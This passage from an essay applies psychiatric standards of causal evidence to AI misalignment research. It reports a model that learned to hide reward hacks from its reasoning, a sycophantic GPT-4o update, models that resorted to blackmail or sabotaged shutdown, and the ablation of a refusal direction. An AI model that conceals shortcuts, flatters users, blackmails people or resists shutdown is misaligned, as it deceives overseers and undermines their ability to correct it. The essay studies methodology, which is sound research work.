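Some failures that nobody planted can also be traced to a single change in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

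During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The penalty mostly taught the model to say less about hacking, so anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have thought it was working.

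Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The explanation is convincing because this comparison shows what happened without the suspected cause. The evidence is still limited, because the penalised run was a small, existing one that was not part of any released model, and the two runs were not identical. The explanation also covers only the model's growing silence. The model was already taking shortcuts when the run began, some of them silently, so the penalty can't be the original cause of the shortcuts or the silence.

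### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI pointed to several changes rather than one when it explained why an update had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The version of GPT-4o it released on 25 April 2025 flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

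One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the problem worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 2 points, and two changes each add 1.2 points to the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.8, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4.

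In this case, removing either change would eliminate the sycophancy, whereas in a model with a backup mechanism, removing one cause has no effect. A researcher who tested only the thumbs-up signal would find that sycophancy disappeared without it and might call it *the* cause, but a colleague who tested only the other change could conclude the same about that change.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Google's comparison. It is also convenient for the company, because it means no single decision was to blame. However, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and that it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

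### Causes in training and mechanisms inside the model

Google and OpenAI explained what happened to their models during training, while most of the research on emergent misalignment is about what is different inside the finished model. Barez and colleagues point out that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. A developer may know exactly which data made a model misbehave without knowing how the model produces the behaviour.

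The same distinction applies in medicine. Someone may become depressed after losing a job, and the depression must also involve some change in the brain. Evidence for the job loss is not evidence against the brain change. The cases in this section differ in which of the two researchers have identified:

| Problem | What happened to the person or model | What changed inside |
|---|---|---|
| Pellagra | Usually a poor diet | Shortage of niacin |
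| General paresis | Infection with syphilis | Bacteria damaged the brain |
| Movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease | Usually unknown | Loss of dopamine cells |
| Depression | Often stressful events, among other things | Disputed |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning on narrow bad data | Partly known |
| Silent shortcuts at Google | Penalty on written reasoning | Not shown by the figures |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Probably several changes together | Not identified |

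Either kind of knowledge can be useful alone. Goldberger prevented pellagra more than 20 years before anyone identified niacin as the missing nutrient, and doctors treat Parkinson's disease without knowing why the cells die. Similarly, a company can stop penalising written reasoning without finding the part of the model responsible for concealing shortcuts. But if researchers don't know how a model was trained, they need to know what to look for inside it.

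A single cause in training can also work through several mechanisms, and different causes can share a mechanism. Training on insecure code clearly made Betley and colleagues' models misaligned, but that doesn't establish whether the effect depends on one direction or many.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) connect the two levels. They start with a direction for a trait such as "evil" and estimate how much each training example pushes the model along it. In the simplest version, an example's score is how far the model's activation for it lies along the direction. They tested this on two small open models, using datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Training again without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training only on those examples strengthened it.

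The retraining makes this good evidence that the selected examples cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the direction causes it, because the direction might reliably identify bad examples without being how the model produces bad answers.

### Copies, reruns and retraining

Much of what psychiatrists find difficult or impossible is routine with an open model:

| Task | In a living patient | In an open model |
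|---|---|---|
| Measure the suspected cause | Mostly through indirect signs | Read every activation |
| Repeat an observation | The patient has changed since the last one | Run the same text and get the same activations |
| Find a control | Use other people, or the patient at another time | Use an identical copy |
| Change one past event | Impossible | Retrain with one thing changed |
| Check whether the result is special | Recruit more people | Try random directions, components or data |

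Identical copies of a model are particularly valuable to researchers. Schulz and Scheuber point out that doctors must judge a change in a patient against other people or the patient's own past, and need further evidence about what caused it. If two copies of a model differ only in their training, the training caused any consistent difference between them. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, so researchers may need more copies, each trained with a different part left out. They also have to repeat the test many times, because a model's output is partly random and even identical copies will not always give the same answer.

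These comparisons can be quick. Kowal and colleagues' simplest method scored 1,000 training examples in 57 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for a standard method. Model researchers can also plan their comparisons in advance, while psychiatrists have sometimes had to wait for an accident, such as the contaminated heroin. But quick experiments make it easier to find a direction that works only by chance.

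### Closed models, artificial failures and frequent updates

Few researchers have this much access to the models that people use most. Companies keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can usually study only what the models write. They can't rerun Google's training with and without the penalty, or retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal. Academic researchers mostly work on smaller open models and have to assume that larger ones fail in similar ways. Even for a company, repeating all of a large model's training to test one suspected cause would be extremely expensive. Repeating a short fine-tuning stage is easier, but some failures may begin earlier in training.

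A planted failure can look like a natural one but have a different cause, a problem psychiatrists know well. Schulz and Scheuber describe a 1958 report by the psychiatrist Philip Connell on 42 patients whose psychosis under amphetamine looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later produced the psychosis in volunteers, who recovered within days of stopping the drug. Amphetamine plainly caused the psychosis in those people, but this didn't show that schizophrenia arises in the same way. Solomon Snyder argued that the two share a mechanism because the same drugs relieve both. A shared response to treatment is better evidence than resemblance, but it also misled people about antidepressants.

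A model trained to be deceptive may likewise resemble a naturally deceptive one only on the surface. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour developed more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. Researchers could find out by applying the same tools to failures like Google's, where the developers know what changed in training but did not intend the problem.

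Models also change much faster than brains. When OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophantic update, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Before release, Anthropic replaced the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resorted to blackmail with one that rarely did. Psychiatrists can test a claim from 1965 on patients today because the human brain has not changed since. By the time interpretability researchers have confirmed what caused a failure in one model, most users may have moved to another, and the researchers will have to check whether the explanation applies to the new model too.

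## What evidence a single-cause claim needs

Researchers need a testable definition of "cause" to decide whether a shortage of norepinephrine causes depression, or whether one direction causes misalignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the interventionist account, which resembles how many statisticians and experimenters already think. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second.

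### What counts as an intervention

A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both. Moving the needle by hand will not bring on a storm, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. But changing a suspected cause to test it can also mislead. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because being treated encourages them, making the drug seem to work.

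The philosopher James Woodward therefore sets conditions for a proper intervention. Suppose a psychiatrist gives patients a drug that raises norepinephrine, to find out whether norepinephrine affects mood:

1. The drug must set the level of norepinephrine, overriding whatever normally determines it.
2. The drug must not affect mood except through norepinephrine.
3. Whatever determines who gets the drug must not affect mood in some other way.
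4. The drug must leave the other causes of mood as they were.

*Loneliness as Cause* gives the example of a trial that randomly assigns depressed patients to a drug or a comparison group. Random assignment prevents doctors from giving the drug mainly to patients who were about to recover anyway. Such a trial can show that taking the drug causes recovery, but not that norepinephrine does, because a drug like imipramine also acts on serotonin, histamine and acetylcholine, and any of these might affect mood.

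Interpretability researchers rely on the same idea. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from a model's run on an intact text into its run on a corrupted one. If this restores the right answer, the copied activations helped to produce it. Adding a steering vector is also an intervention, but often a poor one by Woodward's standard, because the vector can change harmful intent, tone and other things at once. The researcher then knows that the vector changed the answers, but not which of its effects on the model was responsible.

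*Interventionist causal models in psychiatry* (Kendler and Campbell, 2008) recommends this account to psychiatrists because it addresses what they most want to know, which is what would happen if they intervened. The account also separates whether something is a cause from how it works. *Top-Down Causation in Psychiatric Disorders* (Kendler and Woodward, 2021) extends the account to psychological causes such as religious beliefs.

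Even if an experiment shows that norepinephrine is one cause of depression, there may be many others. In *Causation and Causal Explanation in Psychiatry*, Kalis, Strijbos and colleagues (2017) see little evidence that major depression has a relatively simple causal path common to all patients.

Causes also differ in how stable and how specific they are. A stable cause has the same effect under many conditions. Niacin shortage is fairly stable, since it produces pellagra whether it comes from a poor diet or alcoholism. Low serotonin is much less stable, because lowering serotonin brings back symptoms in some recovered patients but does nothing to most healthy people. A specific cause has few effects besides the one in question. The "desperate" vector is not very specific, because it increased both blackmail and cheating. An unstable or unspecific cause is still a cause, but a poor candidate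 for the single explanation of a disorder.

*Identifying Causes in Psychiatry* objects that interventionism doesn't work when the things under study are connected in some non-causal way. If a low mood *consists of* certain brain activity, nobody can change the mood without changing the activity. The same difficulty could arise with personas. If "reckless persona" is only a name for a pattern of activations, it makes no sense to ask whether the persona causes the pattern. Researchers can still ask whether the pattern causes harmful answers, which is what matters for most claims about misalignment.

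### Why relief is weak evidence

A successful treatment should raise confidence in the theory behind it, but often only slightly. Suppose there are 1,000 theories about the causes of various illnesses, each of which implies a treatment. Suppose also that 100 of the theories are true, and that the treatment works for 90 percent of the true theories and 60 percent of the false ones. The rate for false theories can be this high because a treatment can work by acting somewhere other than the cause, and because researchers often build a theory around a treatment they already know works.

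Treatments would then succeed for 90 true theories and 540 false ones. The chance that a theory with a successful treatment is true is 90 ÷ 630, or about 14 percent, compared with 10 percent before anyone tried the treatment. The general rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Here the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:6, because the treatment is 1.5 times as likely to work if the theory is true (0.9 ÷ 0.6). A second, independent success would raise the probability from about 14 to 20 percent. If the second drug is a near copy of the first, it will probably work whether or not the theory is true, and the probability will hardly change. Many antidepressants were this weaker kind of evidence, because companies had selected them for their resemblance to imipramine.

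A prediction that rival theories would rarely make is much more informative. Suppose the next prediction comes true for 80 percent of the true theories and only 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 72 true theories and 27 false ones, so the probability that a theory is true rises from 14 to 73 percent. It would take seven more independent successful treatments to raise it as far. If the prediction fails, the probability drops from 14 to about 3 percent.

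Lowering catecholamines in healthy people was close to a test of this kind, since few other theories implied that they would become depressed. They did not, but the depletion was partial and lasted only hours, so the experiment might have missed the effect even if the theory was true. If the chance of seeing depression under a true theory was 30 percent instead of 80, the negative result lowers the theory's probability only from 14 to 11 percent.

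The best example in interpretability is the puzzle experiment by Shih and colleagues, whose hypothesis specified an exact answer that random edits rarely produced.

### Seven tests

Relief is one piece of evidence among several. A strong case for a single cause would include all of these tests:

| Test | Question | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the suspected cause occur in untreated patients or unsteered models that have the problem? | The problem often occurs without it |
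| Removal | Does the problem stop when researchers remove the cause? | Much of the problem remains |
| Induction | Does adding the cause produce the problem? | Nothing happens, or only an unnaturally large change works |
| Specificity | Does the intervention do more than a matched random one? | A random direction or an unrelated drug does as much |
| Transfer | Does the result hold in other patients, datasets and models? | The effect disappears or reverses |
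| Prediction | Does the claim correctly predict cases that nobody used in forming it? | Its predictions are no better than guesses |
| Rivals | Do results favour this explanation where others disagree with it? | Another explanation fits as well or better |

A real cause can fail some of these tests. Removing it may leave the problem in place because a backup mechanism takes over. Introducing it may not produce the problem because other factors are also needed, as with syphilis, which never led to paresis in most people who had it. Such a failure shows that the cause is not the only one, or is not enough by itself. Researchers therefore need to decide which of these two claims they are testing before they run the experiment.

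A random control for the specificity test should involve as many directions as the real intervention and a similar share of the model's ordinary activity. Nadaf's control may not have done so.

Researchers often don't compare their explanation with rival ones. Schulz and Scheuber found such a comparison in only three of the 43 studies they examined, and all three were inconclusive. They describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps that shows why the choice of measurement matters. One group of people received a shock after seeing a face, another watched someone else get the shock, and a third was only told to expect one. All three groups showed the same fear response when the face was visible. When the face appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told to expect a shock no longer responded. Someone who used only visible faces would have concluded that the three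 kinds of learning were alike.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation that passes many tests may still not be the only one available. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of a network so small that they could try every possible circuit (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had to turn its output on when exactly one of two inputs was on.

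A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on, but not both. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. The aim was to find out which algorithm the network used, and where.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each one's neurons as logical steps in an average of 536 different ways. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the steps. For a match to count, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons had to have the same effect on the output. Even with this demanding intervention test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

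Larger networks had more explanations. When the search started with circuits, the median number rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. A search of the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 working circuits.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem, since many of the circuits must overlap heavily. The search also tested only whether a part could do the job alone, not whether the network normally relied on it. Language models are also very different from these small networks. They perform many tasks, and the small networks had fewer valid explanations when they had to learn several tasks, at least up to four. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve it in the small ones, because no single circuit was the simplest.

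For misalignment, this means that a set of attention heads can explain a model's harmful answers without being the only set that does. Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the behaviour. Such an explanation is often enough for choosing a remedy, but people who settle for it can't claim to have found *the* cause.

### The tests applied to three claims

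The evidence for a catecholamine shortage, for one direction behind all emergent misalignment, and for a persona subspace in one model compares as follows:

| Test | Catecholamine shortage in depression | One direction in all emergently misaligned models | Persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Mixed: urine tests disagreed and were a poor guide to the brain | Mixed: directions were similar across kinds of advice, but not between medical advice and code | Passed: removing it from misaligned models changed their answers |
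| Removal | Mixed: raising norepinephrine helps many patients but not all | Mixed: ablation reduced misalignment without eliminating it | Mixed: removal prevented all misalignment during training but only 36% afterwards |
| Induction | Failed: brief depletion did not make healthy people depressed | Passed: adding a general direction made an aligned model misaligned | Passed: up to 45% of answers became misaligned |
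| Specificity | Failed: drugs that act on serotonin work about as well | Mixed: random features rarely caused misalignment, but the test across datasets lacked a random control | Passed: random subspaces had almost no effect |
| Transfer | Mixed: depletion caused relapse after desipramine but rarely after fluoxetine | Failed: removing the code direction made a medical model worse | Not done in other models |
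| Prediction | Failed: MHPG did not predict who would respond to treatment | Mixed: the "toxic persona" feature also rose in some models that seemed aligned | Mixed: misalignment disappeared, but so did behaviour that Nadaf expected to remain |
| Rivals | Failed: the revised monoamine theory fits the depletion results better | Mixed: distance from the training data also predicts harmful answers | Mixed: writing style is an unlikely explanation, but a general inability to portray bad characters is not |

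Some of these marks are debatable. One could argue that nobody has properly tested patients for a catecholamine shortage, or produced a lasting one in healthy people. The failed transfer test for the shared direction used one pair of datasets, although one clear exception is enough to disprove a claim about *all* misaligned models. A narrower claim, that models trained on bad advice share much of their mechanism, would do better.

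The persona subspace claim has the best results partly because it is so narrow. All of those results come from one study of one model, and an independent repetition would strengthen the evidence more than another test by the same researcher. Even in that model, most of the misbehaviour remained when Nadaf removed the subspace after training. The subspace is probably a cause of emergent misalignment in that model, but the evidence does not show that it is the only cause.

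Adding up the marks would be a mistake because the tests are not independent or equally important. A claim that passes the induction and specificity tests but fails the transfer test may be true of the model studied without being true of others.

### A call for stronger evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose standards for research on "anthropomorphic misalignment", which means failures that people describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

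- **Behavioural** evidence shows how often a model does something under stated conditions.
- **Functional** evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful consequences, such as misleading users.
- **Causal-mechanistic** evidence shows why the behaviour happens, using interventions and tests of other explanations.

A study can provide one kind of evidence without the others, and can find a narrow mechanism without showing any wider harm. Problems arise when researchers describe behavioural evidence in causal language. For example, one group reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and the group called this self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

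Gupta and colleagues also scored the same set of model answers with different AI judges and slightly different rules, such as whether an answer exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Small differences between studies of emergent misalignment may therefore come from the scoring alone. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judge scores both sides.

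In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 percent were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on crude toilet themes. Some of the effect in other studies may come from the data being odd rather than bad. The rates of 20 percent or more in many experiments are too high for oddness to explain fully, but a rate of 5 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on harmless, unusual data.

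Two published deception probes often classified honest text as deceptive when it resembled deception. Examples included sarcasm, games in which the model gives only wrong answers, and deceptive lines that it was asked to translate. The probes were therefore probably responding to falsehood or role-play as well as to any intention to deceive.

In their checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to name two to five other explanations in advance and to include a harmless change as a control. Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism should also show that their intervention affects the target behaviour more than it affects related behaviours. Nadaf's removal experiment might not meet this last requirement, because it removed the narrow bad advice along with the broad misalignment.

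*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, has been cited as a model of causal evidence. They removed one direction from the internal activations of several open models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their general abilities. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to refusal. But refusal now appears to involve several directions, so a study can meet the causal standard without showing that there is only one cause.

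One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Opponents of regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues answer that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they don't describe it as settled. They think behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, disclosure and further research. This is a good answer for precautions with small downsides, but it helps less when the downsides are large, as with withholding a useful model, because someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

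Researchers could also follow a checklist just for show. The first report of a striking effect doesn't need a perfectly calibrated judge, because most changes in scoring won't erase a difference between 0 and 20 percent. A claim that a remedy reduces misalignment from 8 to 6 percent needs much more careful measurement. Later studies that reuse the same questions and judge are most likely to need the extra checks.

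### Using a fix without knowing the cause

Doctors prescribe SSRIs without knowing what causes depression. This is reasonable because trials measured whether patients felt better, not merely whether their serotonin rose. An AI developer can likewise use a steering vector or further fine-tuning that nobody fully understands, if controlled tests show that it reduces the harm and has acceptable side effects.

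Without knowing the cause, however, the developer can't easily predict where the fix will fail. That may be tolerable if failures are mild, easy to notice and easy to reverse, but much less so if they are rare, hidden or severe. Gupta and colleagues think causal evidence is appropriate when developers need to show that a system will remain highly reliable under new conditions.

Such a fix needs closer monitoring than one whose mechanism is known:

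- **Measure the harm in a way that the fix does not affect.** Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less, so its written reasoning was no longer a good guide to how often it took them.
- **Test for other kinds of harm.** When Anthropic steered a model away from nervousness, blackmail increased.
- **Repeat the tests after every update and in unfamiliar situations.** A vector from one version of a model may not do the same thing in the next.
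- **Check whether the problem returns by another route.** Models have relearned a trait along new directions after researchers penalised the old ones.

The tests must also be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model fails once in every 1,000 conversations, a developer who examines 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Examining about 3,000 raises that chance to 95 percent. These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the judge recognises every failure.

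Sengupta and colleagues want outside auditors, certifiers and insurers to use evidence from inside models. They warn that "explanation theater", a persuasive account that fails under scrutiny, could give these groups false confidence. If a company says it has removed a model's "deception direction", an auditor should ask how often the model deceives people in new tests, and how often it does so if the company removes a random direction instead.
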